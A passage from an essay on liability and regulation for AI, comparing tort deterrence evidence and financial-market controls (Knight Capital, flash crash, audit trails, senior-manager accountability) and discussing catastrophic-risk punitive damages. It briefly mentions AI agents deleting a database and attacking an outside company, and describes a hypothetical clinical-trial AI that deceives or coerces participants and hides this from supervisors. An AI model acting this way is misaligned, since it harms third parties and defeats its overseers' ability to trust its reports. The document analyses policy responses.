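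In a wider study of state tort reforms between 1981 and 2000, Rubin and Shepherd found that the reforms were associated with 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, not counting road deaths. They suggest that lower liability costs made products such as medicines and safety equipment cheaper. But one type of reform was associated with more deaths, and the states that changed their laws may have differed from the others in ways the study didn't capture.

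### Experiments

Experiments are less realistic than comparisons between states, but they avoid the problem that states differ in many ways. In *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?* (2012), Cardi, Penfield and Yoon gave more than 700 first-year law students descriptions of risky behavior and asked how likely they would be to engage in it. The stated legal consequences varied at random between students. The threat of criminal punishment made students much less willing to take the risk, but the threat of having to pay damages had only a small effect that was not statistically significant.

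This is weak evidence about companies. The students risked nothing by answering, and people don't always do what they say they would. A company can also ask its lawyers to estimate the cost of a lawsuit and budget for it, which few individuals do before driving tired. The difference between the two threats is still relevant because the senators who want to make reckless AI operators criminally liable are presumably relying on it.

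In experiments where more than 200 people could gain or lose real money, Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard (*Incentivized Torts*, 2021) found that liability shared among a group could encourage harmful behavior. Some subjects were as likely to cause harm as they would have been with no liability, and they had a reason to act alongside as many other wrongdoers as possible.

Suppose four companies each save $3 million by skipping a safeguard, and together they cause $20 million of harm. If a court divides the damages equally, each pays $5 million and loses $2 million overall. If eight companies cause the same total harm, each pays $2.5 million and gains $500,000. Several companies often contribute to an AI agent's accident, as in the PocketOS case, so this result is more relevant to AI than most laboratory findings. Dividing damages according to what each company could have prevented, as Reed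 and colleagues suggest, would reduce the problem.

### The dispute over product liability

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell, two economists who had done much to build the theory of deterrence, made the most prominent attack on product liability. They argued that it often does more harm than good for widely sold products. Companies already have reasons to make such products safe, because customers avoid dangerous ones and regulators set standards, so product liability can only prevent harm that these two forces don't. Yet the two sides spend on average more than a dollar on legal costs for each dollar that reaches a victim. A system that pays victims $100 million therefore has to prevent more than $100 million of harm to justify its legal costs on grounds of safety alone.

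Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that the evidence was far too weak to justify giving up product liability for a whole class of products. They also rejected Polinsky and Shavell's framing, arguing that a comparison of accident rates with lawyers' fees leaves out one purpose of tort law, which is to let a person whom a manufacturer has wronged demand an answer from it. This purpose is close to Bovens's idea of accountability.

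Polinsky and Shavell's argument about safety is more useful for AI, and it may support liability in some cases. They accept that product liability may be desirable where market forces and regulation are weak. Both are fairly weak when an AI system harms an outsider. Hugging Face couldn't punish OpenAI by taking its business elsewhere, and the United States has no binding federal safety standard for frontier models. Market pressure works better for a coding agent, because customers soon hear about deleted databases. It may work badly for a companion chatbot, because the features that harm some users may also keep them coming back.

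Their argument also implies that liability becomes less valuable as regulation improves. Someone who opposes new rules therefore has more reason to want strong liability than someone who expects strict rules.

### Fewer new products

In the 1980s, a small company called Vitek made jaw implants coated with Teflon bought from DuPont. Many of the implants broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, whose Teflon had cost only a few cents per implant. DuPont generally won, but the lawsuits cost it far more than it had earned from the sales. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling materials to many makers of permanent implants.

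Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared medical implants with other technologies before and after polymer suppliers were sued over implants. They found a large drop in implant innovation but no significant change in patenting of the polymers themselves. Implant makers depended on the suppliers, who had other customers and could carry on without them. In 1998, Congress gave suppliers of such materials some protection from lawsuits.

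A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model is in a similar position to DuPont. If it had to pay for everything that went wrong in a hospital's diagnostic tool, it might refuse to sell to hospitals, which would probably be a small part of its business. This is a good reason not to hold a developer liable when the fault lay entirely in how someone else used the model, but a weaker one when the model itself was at fault.

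In a later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) looked at leading medical device firms that faced lawsuits over their own products. After a lawsuit, the defendant became less likely to introduce new products, as did other firms selling the same type of device. Galasso and Luo found no such decline in other types of device and no slowdown in patenting, so the firms seem to have kept inventing but become more cautious about what they sold.

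Whether that caution is good depends on whether the products that never appeared were dangerous or would have helped patients, which a count of new products can't show. These studies do at least show that companies, not only individuals, respond to the threat of lawsuits.

### What carries over to AI developers

No published study appears to have measured how AI companies change their conduct after a lawsuit. The available evidence is expert opinion and a few suggestive events. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects negligence law to push AI companies toward better testing and controls, as he says it has in computer security. He also thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law, at least if they see AI as useful. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress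 does* (2026) suggests that rulings in the chatbot cases could force companies to tighten their safeguards.

Some companies have already tightened their protections for minors. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters that November, about a year after Megan Garcia sued. But the Federal Trade Commission had also ordered both companies in September 2025 to hand over information about how they protect children, and senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before Character.AI announced its change. The lawsuits may have caused the changes, or contributed to the political pressure that did, but nobody can tell from the dates alone.

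A proper study would be difficult. There are only a few leading developers, and each sells much the same model everywhere, so there is no obvious group of unaffected companies to compare them with. There may also be too few incidents to detect a change. If a company has 100 serious incidents a year, a 10% fall could easily be due to chance. It would need about 800 a year for a fall of that size from one year to the next to stand out clearly, assuming that failures are independent and that the company looks equally hard for incidents in both years.

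The older studies have a more basic limitation. They compare more liability with less, while regulation stays in place.

| Setting | What changed | What stayed in force |
|---|---|---|
| No-fault states | Drivers faced fewer lawsuits | Driving licenses, speed limits and traffic police |
| States with malpractice caps | Courts could award less | Medical licenses and hospital inspections |
| Military hospitals | Some patients could not sue | Military medical standards and discipline |
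| Older small aircraft | Manufacturers stopped paying for accidents | Aircraft inspections and pilot licenses |

These studies can therefore help a government decide whether to add liability to regulation, but they provide very little evidence about replacing regulation with liability. Liability might achieve more on its own, because companies would not already have taken the easy precautions that regulators require. It might also achieve less, because lawsuits often depend on the safety rules and records that regulation supplies. Helland and Tabarrok took their own accident data from two federal agencies. None of this research tests Sacks's claim that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI developers.

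AI developers also differ from drivers, doctors and pilots in ways that could make liability more or less effective. Careless drivers and pilots may die in their own accidents, and most doctors care about their patients, so all of them have strong reasons to be careful regardless of the law. A developer's staff are in no physical danger when an agent deletes a stranger's data, so liability has more room to make them careful. But the company pays the damages, which may hardly affect the manager who approved a release. Some financial regulators hold senior bankers personally responsible partly for this reason.

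Lawsuits are also slow compared with AI development. Garcia's son died in February 2024, and Character Technologies agreed to settle almost two years later. In that time a developer may replace its model several times, so engineers will learn the result of a case too late for it to help much with the decisions they are making now.

The people in these studies generally knew how to be more careful. A driver can slow down, and a pilot can stay on the ground at night. AI companies also know some simple precautions, such as keeping separate backups, and liability is most likely to make them use these more. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model won't misbehave. Liability may lead companies to spend more on finding out, but evidence from drivers and doctors can't show whether they would succeed.

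## How financial regulators handle automated systems they cannot predict

Financial regulators have for decades supervised companies that can't fully predict what their own software will do. Most trading programs follow fixed rules, so an engineer could in principle work out how any one of them will respond to a given price. But nobody can work out the overall result, because it also depends on thousands of other programs that react within milliseconds. Trading companies bear much of the cost of their own errors and must also follow detailed safety rules, so their accidents can show the separate effects of bearing losses and following rules.

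### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in American shares. In its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, traced the firm's trouble to old code called Power Peg. This code split customers' orders into smaller ones, and a counter stopped it once it had bought or sold enough. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software, which left the old code unable to detect when an order was complete. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the change.

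In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on August 1. The new code reused a flag, or on/off setting, that had once activated Power Peg. The new code was supposed to replace the old Power Peg code on eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody noticed, because Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server ran customers' orders through the old code and kept sending new orders to the exchanges long after it had filled the original ones. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit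 to the software that sent the orders. Engineers searching for the fault then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, a fault at Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The firm accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million.

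### What the loss and the rule each did

Knight bore this $460 million loss itself, immediately and without a lawsuit. That is a much stronger incentive than any AI developer gets from liability, and in the economic model a company that expects to pay for every accident takes the right amount of care. Yet Knight skipped a very cheap precaution, having a second technician check the work. If that check had cost $500, it would have been worth doing to cut the chance of the loss by anything more than about one in 920,000. Knight probably never made that calculation, because its managers don't seem to have considered that a missed server could threaten the whole company.

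A single failure doesn't show that the fear of losses is useless, since that fear may have led other brokers to check their servers. But Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The loss led Knight to fix that system, but the firm didn't ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC concluded that Knight had reacted "narrowly".

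Existing regulation didn't prevent the accident either. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010 and fully in force by the end of November 2011, required brokers to have controls that would stop mistaken orders before they reached the market. Knight reviewed its own controls and decided that it complied, but it didn't consider what would happen if the software that sent the orders malfunctioned. A rule that relies on companies to inspect themselves will often fail to catch dangers they haven't thought of. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certification the rule required, but because of a drafting error that nobody noticed, the document said only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

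In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it can't have added much deterrence. The rest of the settlement was more useful, because Knight had to hire an independent consultant and adopt the consultant's recommendations, and the SEC published an account detailed enough for other brokers to check their own systems against. By then Knight was no longer independent. Investors had rescued it with $400 million within days of the accident, and it had merged with a rival in July 2013.

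### Limits on what a program can do

The market access rule requires brokers to block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that are clearly wrong in price or size, or that look like duplicates. Brokers can set these limits in advance without foreseeing why an order might be wrong.

Knight's loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion in positions it had built up. If an automatic limit had stopped it at $50 million in positions, a 7% loss would have been about $3.5 million. The limit would have worked equally well if the cause had been a hacker, a typing error or an AI model.

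The European Union's rules, which have applied since January 2018, go further. A company must test a trading algorithm away from the live market before using it and again after any substantial change. It must release the algorithm cautiously, with limits such as caps on the number and value of its orders, and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. If an algorithm repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated person turns it back on. A control like that might have stopped Power Peg within seconds. The testing rules depend on prediction, since they are meant to show that an algorithm won't behave in unintended ways, but the limits and the automatic shutoff apply even if the tests are wrong.

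These controls work only as well as companies set them up. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but they let the trader dismiss a pop-up containing hundreds of warnings without reading them all. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it gradually over the day, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Several European markets briefly fell, and British regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in 2024. The controls were poor, but they and the gradual selling limited sales to about 0.3% of the mistaken order.

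### The flash crash and trading halts

A limit on one company can't prevent problems that arise from how companies interact. On May 6, 2010, a fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The manager set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, those traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

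That explanation comes from a joint report by the SEC and the regulator of futures markets. Some researchers think it overstates the importance of the selling program, and in 2015 prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, noted in a letter to the SEC that the crash cut the value of American shares by nearly $1 trillion. Most of that value returned within minutes.

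The futures price began to recover after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. The pause gave buyers time to return, and the exchange didn't need to know what had caused the fall. Regulators then introduced pauses across the stock market. Trades in a large company's shares must normally stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the shares stops for five minutes. The whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If the fall reaches 20%, the market closes until the next day.

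Halts can have surprising effects. On August 24, 2015, exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because traders couldn't price a fund while those shares weren't trading. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and abandoned it within a week, because investors seemed to rush to sell before trading stopped. Regulators can halt trading programs without predicting what they will do, but they need some idea of how people will react to the halt.

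### A record of every order

The two American regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the flash crash, partly because no single record showed who had placed which orders. In response, the SEC required the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) in July 2012, under Rule 613, and approved a detailed plan for it in November 2016. The CAT records every order for American shares and options, along with changes, cancellations and resulting trades, so investigators can follow an order from one company to another.

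The Consolidated Audit Trail is most useful when harm results from several companies' actions, or when someone is trying to hide what they did. It doesn't stop anything as it happens, and it wouldn't have helped much in Knight Capital's case, where the company responsible was obvious and had its own records. A shared log for AI agents would have the same uses and limits.

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has cost far more than planned. In November 2016, the upper estimate of its running costs was about $55 million a year, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Seeks Comments on Reining In CAT* (2026). According to the SEC, the initial budget for 2025 was about $249 million, more than four times as much. The law firm Katten, in *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model*, puts the cost of building the system at more than $500 million.

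The stock exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body run the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), and much of the dispute has been over who pays for it. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan that let the exchanges pass their share of the costs to brokers. A brokers' trade group and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged the plan, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court struck it down but left the CAT itself intact (Sidley, *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2025). The SEC has since approved a temporary arrangement that splits the CAT cost of each trade evenly between the exchange or other self-regulatory body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker (FindKnowDo, *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). The same two challengers are now contesting another SEC order in the same court, and the Cato Institute has filed a brief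 supporting them (2026).

Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reported that the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613 on November 20, 2026. The proposal would keep the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) but bring it under the SEC's direct control, according to Traders Magazine's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). In August, Atkins had told the exchanges that companies would keep reporting through the existing infrastructure and that the change would probably not be complete until late 2027 (*SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, 2026). He also wrote that the SEC had stopped collecting personally identifiable information through the CAT, which had been one of the main complaints about it. Better Markets had urged the SEC in June not to dismantle the CAT any further.

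An audit trail for AI agents could run into the same problems. Companies will resist paying for a record meant mainly to help regulators catch them, and the public will worry about who can read it. A government that wants one should decide who pays for it, who controls it and what it leaves out before companies spend years building it.

### Checking a bank's models

Banks use mathematical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another American banking regulator issued guidance on the risk that a model is wrong or misused. They told banks to keep a list of their models, have someone independent test each one before use, and compare its predictions with what happened. They also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise and authority to have a model changed.

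JPMorgan Chase had a process for reviewing its models, but in January 2012 its reviewers approved a flawed one. The new model cut the estimated risk of one trading portfolio from $132 million to $66 million. It relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look less volatile than it was. The bank eventually lost about $6.2 billion on the portfolio.

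In April 2026, American banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a more flexible version that excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. Banks still have a general duty to manage the risks of these systems, but they no longer have guidance on how to do so. The Bank of England's version, in force since May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital, covers AI. It also requires these banks to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework.

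Regulators have gone further with the models that banks use to measure trading losses, requiring banks to hold more capital when those models predict poorly. Under international rules from 1996, a bank's model had to produce a daily loss figure that the bank's actual losses would exceed on only 1% of trading days, or 2.5 days in a year of 250. The bank then had to hold capital equal to at least three times a loss estimate from the same model. If actual losses exceeded the daily figure too often, the multiplier rose.

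| Days in a year when losses exceeded the model's figure | Capital multiplier | Chance of this if the model is accurate | Chance if the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3 | 89% | 13% |
| 5 to 9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | 11% | 65% |
| 10 or more | 4 | Less than 0.1% | 22% |

This system combines rules set in advance with accountability after the fact. The bank has to predict how often its losses will exceed a stated figure, the regulator checks the prediction against actual losses, and a bank whose model does badly must hold more capital. A regulator could similarly ask a company to state its AI agents' failure rate, then require more safeguards or insurance if the real rate turned out to be higher. But a bank gets a clear result every trading day and expects to exceed its figure on one day in 100, while an agent's failures may be much rarer and harder to notice. The 1996 system also did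 little to prevent the 2008 financial crisis, because models based on calm years had greatly underestimated how bad a crisis could be.

### Making a named manager responsible

After that crisis, British politicians were angry that senior bankers had escaped punishment by saying they hadn't known what was happening, or that everyone had decided together. They responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and to most other financial companies since December 2019. Each company must tell regulators which senior manager is responsible for which part of the business, and must certify every year that other staff whose jobs could cause serious harm are fit to do them.

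If a company breaks a rule, regulators can punish the manager responsible for that area, but they have to prove that the manager didn't take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach. Parliament originally wanted managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime started. The "reasonable steps" test resembles negligence, except that the responsible manager is already known when the breach happens.

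The closest case to an AI accident involved TSB, a bank that moved about 5 million customers to a new computer system in April 2018. Many couldn't use their accounts, and the bank took until December to return to normal. It paid customers £32.7 million, and regulators fined it £48.65 million. In April 2023, one of those regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. A sister company had built the system and told TSB that it was ready. Abarca had not made sure that TSB checked this properly, including whether the sister company's own suppliers were ready. The regulator expected him to ask for better evidence, not to predict which part would fail. A bank that takes an AI developer's word that a model is safe is in a similar position.

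The case also shows the regime's limits, since the fine came five years after the failure. Such fines are rare. The first went to Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, who paid £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and only a few have followed. The small number could mean that managers have become more careful or that regulators find these cases hard to prove.

In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the companies surveyed said the regime had improved people's behavior. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the companies were answering their own regulator and no one compared them with similar companies outside the regime. The regime is also expensive to run, and in 2025 the government proposed halving its administrative burden.

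The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial companies, asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to consider how AI might change retail finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles a person may play, from operating an AI tool directly to observing while the AI acts within set limits. Mills thinks the regime works well in the first three, where people still make the decisions. He warns that when people only approve the AI's actions or watch the results, a regulator may be unable to identify who was responsible in practice, or the responsible person may have no "meaningful human control".

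The first of these worries seems less serious than the second. Every company has already told the regulator who is in charge of each area, and according to the review's table, accountability "remains clear but harder to exercise" even in the last role. It is harder to decide what a manager should have done about a system that makes thousands of decisions a day and can't reliably explain them. But a manager can set spending limits, make sure someone can switch the system off, test it and keep records. Reasonable steps for an AI agent may therefore be very similar to the controls that regulators already require for trading algorithms.

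Companies told the review that they wanted guidance on what these steps are. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expected the FCA to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026. Such guidance would make the regime fairer, but it might also weaken it. Reed and colleagues point out that regulators often ask companies that followed guidance only to fix the problem. Regulators would then mostly be checking whether people were diligent, even though the regime is supposed to judge results.

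Mills also makes a good argument for personal accountability. In a race to adopt AI, a company may treat fines as a cost of growth, but a manager can't so easily pass on a personal penalty. Personal penalties would have suited the Knight case, where the order punished only the company. But the regime covers only people at regulated financial companies, not the developers who supply their models. The Treasury can put a supplier under direct supervision if its failure would threaten the financial system, and Reed and colleagues expected it to do so for major AI providers by the end of 2026.

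No single manager is responsible for what many companies' systems do together. Mills warns that if several banks used the same model to decide who could borrow, they might all stop lending to the same kind of customer at once. This could happen even if each manager had taken reasonable steps, as each company in the flash crash might have. He therefore wants the FCA to use AI to watch for patterns across companies.

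### Bankers with their own money at risk

A study of New England banks between 1867 and 1880 by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran provides some evidence that bankers take fewer risks when they have more to lose. Under the old law, most of a woman's property became her husband's when she married, so his creditors could take it. In different years, states passed new laws that protected the property of women who married afterwards. If a banker had $10,000 and his wife brought another $10,000 to the marriage, the couple could lose $20,000 if his bank failed under the old law, but only $10,000 under the new one.

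Koudijs and colleagues found that banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital and were more likely to keep extending bad loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The extra risk doesn't seem to have helped the local economy, because investment didn't rise noticeably. Bankers who married under the new laws were often younger, and younger people may take more risks anyway, but states changed their laws at different times, which helps separate the effect of the laws from that of age.

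The law could make shareholders pay as well as managers. Before the 1930s, shareholders in many American banks had double liability. If a bank failed, someone who owned a share with a face value of $100 could lose the share and owe up to another $100 to the bank's creditors. Richard Grossman found that banks in states with this rule took less risk in calm periods than banks in states without it, but that the difference disappeared during widespread financial distress.

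A later study of the Great Depression is more favorable to liability. Felipe Aldunate and colleagues compared about 4,200 similar banks in neighboring states with different liability rules. Banks whose shareholders had only ordinary limited liability were 29% more likely to get into serious trouble than banks whose shareholders had extra liability.

These studies are better evidence for deterrence than most of the research on drivers and doctors. They also concern companies that, like AI developers, mainly risk other people's money. But a small-town banker knew his borrowers and could refuse a risky loan, while an AI executive may not know which decision will make a model safer. The banks had to follow rules on capital and lending, so the studies again compare more liability with less, not liability with regulation.

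Double liability did not guarantee payment either. Many shareholders couldn't pay when a bank failed, especially in a depression, and officials typically collected only about half of what shareholders owed. In the 1930s, Congress introduced federal deposit insurance to assure depositors that they would get their money back even if the shareholders were ruined. It also began to phase out double liability for national banks.

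### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Market prices make financial harm unusually easy to measure. Knight Capital could calculate its loss within days, and a capital limit works because software can compare an order's value with a set amount. No similar measure exists for the harm from a false tip to the police or a chatbot's effect on a teenager. A company could still limit how many records an agent may delete or how much it may spend, but these limits would miss harm that depends on what the agent says.

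Trading also passes through a small number of exchanges, which can stop it. AI agents act through millions of websites and computer systems, and nobody can pause them all. The closest equivalents to exchanges are the companies that many agents depend on, such as model developers, cloud providers and payment networks. The cloud provider Railway, for example, could have delayed the PocketOS deletion without knowing anything about the model that issued the command. An agent running on someone's own computer with a downloaded model would be much harder to stop.

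Exchanges can also sometimes reverse a mistake. After the flash crash, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from where the shares had been trading shortly before. By the time of Knight's losses, exchanges had stricter rules about which trades they could cancel, and they cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks. Even so, most of the money Knight lost went to other traders rather than being destroyed. Regulators cannot undo the theft of a password, the leak of a medical file or a death.

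Knight's shareholders also bore most of the harm that Knight caused, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that had no say in the test. Knight failed to check a server even though it risked losing $460 million of its own money, so the threat of a lawsuit may not be enough to make a developer protect third parties.

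## Harms too large to pay for or impossible to undo

Knight Capital lost $460 million, and investors rescued it within days. An AI developer might one day do far more damage than any investor would cover. For scale, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. A court could order a company to pay for a disaster of that size, but the company might still lack the money.

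### A company can lose only what it owns

A company that can't pay the full damages a court could award is called judgment-proof. As in the model of minimum standards, such a company takes only as much care as the possible loss of its own assets justifies. Shavell (1986) analyzes the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets, and its model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A safeguard that costs $300 million a year would cut the chance to 0.5%. This would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year (0.5% of $100 billion), so the safeguard is worth buying for society. But the company can't lose more than its $20 billion, so the safeguard would save it only $100 million a year (0.5% of $20 billion), and it declines.

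The best level of care satisfies −p′(x)H = 1, where H is the harm, but the company chooses its care as if the harm were only as large as its assets, y. This developer's assets are a fifth of the harm, so it stops spending on care when another dollar would still prevent five dollars of expected harm.

The company will also take on too much risky activity. Without the safeguard, the model is expected to do $1 billion of harm a year, and the company expects to pay for only $200 million of it. If the model earned $300 million a year, the company would release it, even if nobody else benefited.

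### Whether negligence does better

Strict liability did better in the earlier examples, but Shavell finds that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence. Under strict liability, taking care only makes a payment less likely, whereas under negligence a company that takes enough care owes nothing. A court would expect this developer to buy the safeguard, since it costs less than the harm it prevents. Buying it would save the company its whole expected liability of $200 million, but that is still less than the safeguard's $300 million price, so the company would again decline. A company with a little over $30 billion would buy the safeguard under negligence, but under strict liability it would need more than $60 billion.

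The theory doesn't settle which rule is better in general. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* ranks the rules the opposite way when care requires money rather than effort. In this example, subtracting the safeguard's price from the company's assets barely changes either threshold.

Ramakrishnan argues for negligence over strict liability in cases of mass harm. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of disaster, but a disaster would cost $1 trillion with the first release and could cost $5 trillion with the second, which is more profitable. Under strict liability, the company would lose everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has a reason to choose the safer one, which might persuade a jury that it had been careful. He adds that a company's lawyers could use this argument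 to win support for better testing, but not under strict liability.

In his second example, a developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three levels of safety. The costs to the company in the table are based on his figures and on the assumption that a court excuses the company only if it took at least the required measures.

| Safety measures and their cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Company's cost under strict liability | Under negligence, if the court requires advanced measures | Under negligence, if the court requires comprehensive measures |
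|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Comprehensive measures are best for society, but strict liability leads the company to choose basic ones. A negligence rule leads it to choose advanced measures if the court accepts those as enough. If the court insists on comprehensive measures, the company chooses basic ones, because $200 million is more than it expects to lose however careless it is. A negligence rule can help, as Ramakrishnan says, but in this case only if the court requires less care than is best for society.

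### Harm that money can't repair

Some disasters would leave nobody able to sue. Human extinction is the extreme case, but a smaller disaster could also stop the courts from working. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, thinks most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible.

Courts might still function after a disaster that killed a million people, but the damages could bankrupt any company. At the $10 million per life that US agencies use when they weigh regulations, the loss would be $10 trillion. Weil told AXRP that, as he understood it, insurance policies tend to be capped at around $10 billion, which would cover about 1,000 deaths at that value.

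American law also undervalues deaths. Relatives can sue for their own losses, and the estate can sue for the victim's losses before death, but in almost every state nobody can sue for the value of the life to the person who died. Weil points out that if courts applied this rule literally, the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero. He doesn't expect courts to do this, but he would like legislatures to change the rule.

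Much smaller harms, such as a leaked medical file, can also be impossible to undo. Damages may deter future leaks, but they only roughly compensate the victim for the lost privacy, and fixing the fault that caused the leak protects other people but comes too late for the victim.

Other harms are spread so thinly that nobody sues. If a shopping agent overcharged 50 million people by $4 each, they would lose $200 million, but none would hire a lawyer over $4. A class action could deal with this, but only if somebody noticed the overcharging. It wouldn't help against election misinformation, where Weil agrees with van der Merwe and colleagues that the victims have no legal claim.

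Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, also accepts that some causal chains are too indirect to support a lawsuit. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, rivals learn from them, and a leading company then rushes out a dangerous model to stay ahead. The victims couldn't plausibly sue the first developer. Weil suggests that this may justify regulating open models directly.

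### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

In 2024, Anthropic urged California lawmakers to focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes" instead of enforcing rules beforehand. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, replied that this can't deter the catastrophes that Anthropic's chief executive had warned about, because nobody could collect the damages. He proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. He was still presenting this proposal in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

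Weil's plan starts with strict liability, so that the victim of a smaller accident can win without proving carelessness. Weil argues that negligence law rarely asks whether a company should have released a model at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. He thinks juries would treat a reckless release of an AI model in much the same way. If he is right, the plan needs strict liability less than Weil thinks.

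Weil illustrates punitive damages with a hypothetical drug company that uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that releasing the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would have cost $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion. Dividing that among the participants gives each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

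*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post by Weil, gives a general formula for one victim's punitive damages:

S = N × (Cₚ/Cₜ) × (Eₚ/Eₐ)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages. Cₚ is the victim's ordinary compensation, and Cₜ is the total expected compensable harm. The last term adjusts for how closely the victim's injury is related to the catastrophe. If measures that halved the expected harm to this victim would also halve the catastrophic risk, Eₚ is 1. If they would reduce that risk by only 10%, Eₚ is 0.2. Eₐ is the average of these values across all compensable harms. In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion, Cₚ/Cₜ is one in 100 and the last term is 1, so S is $20 million.

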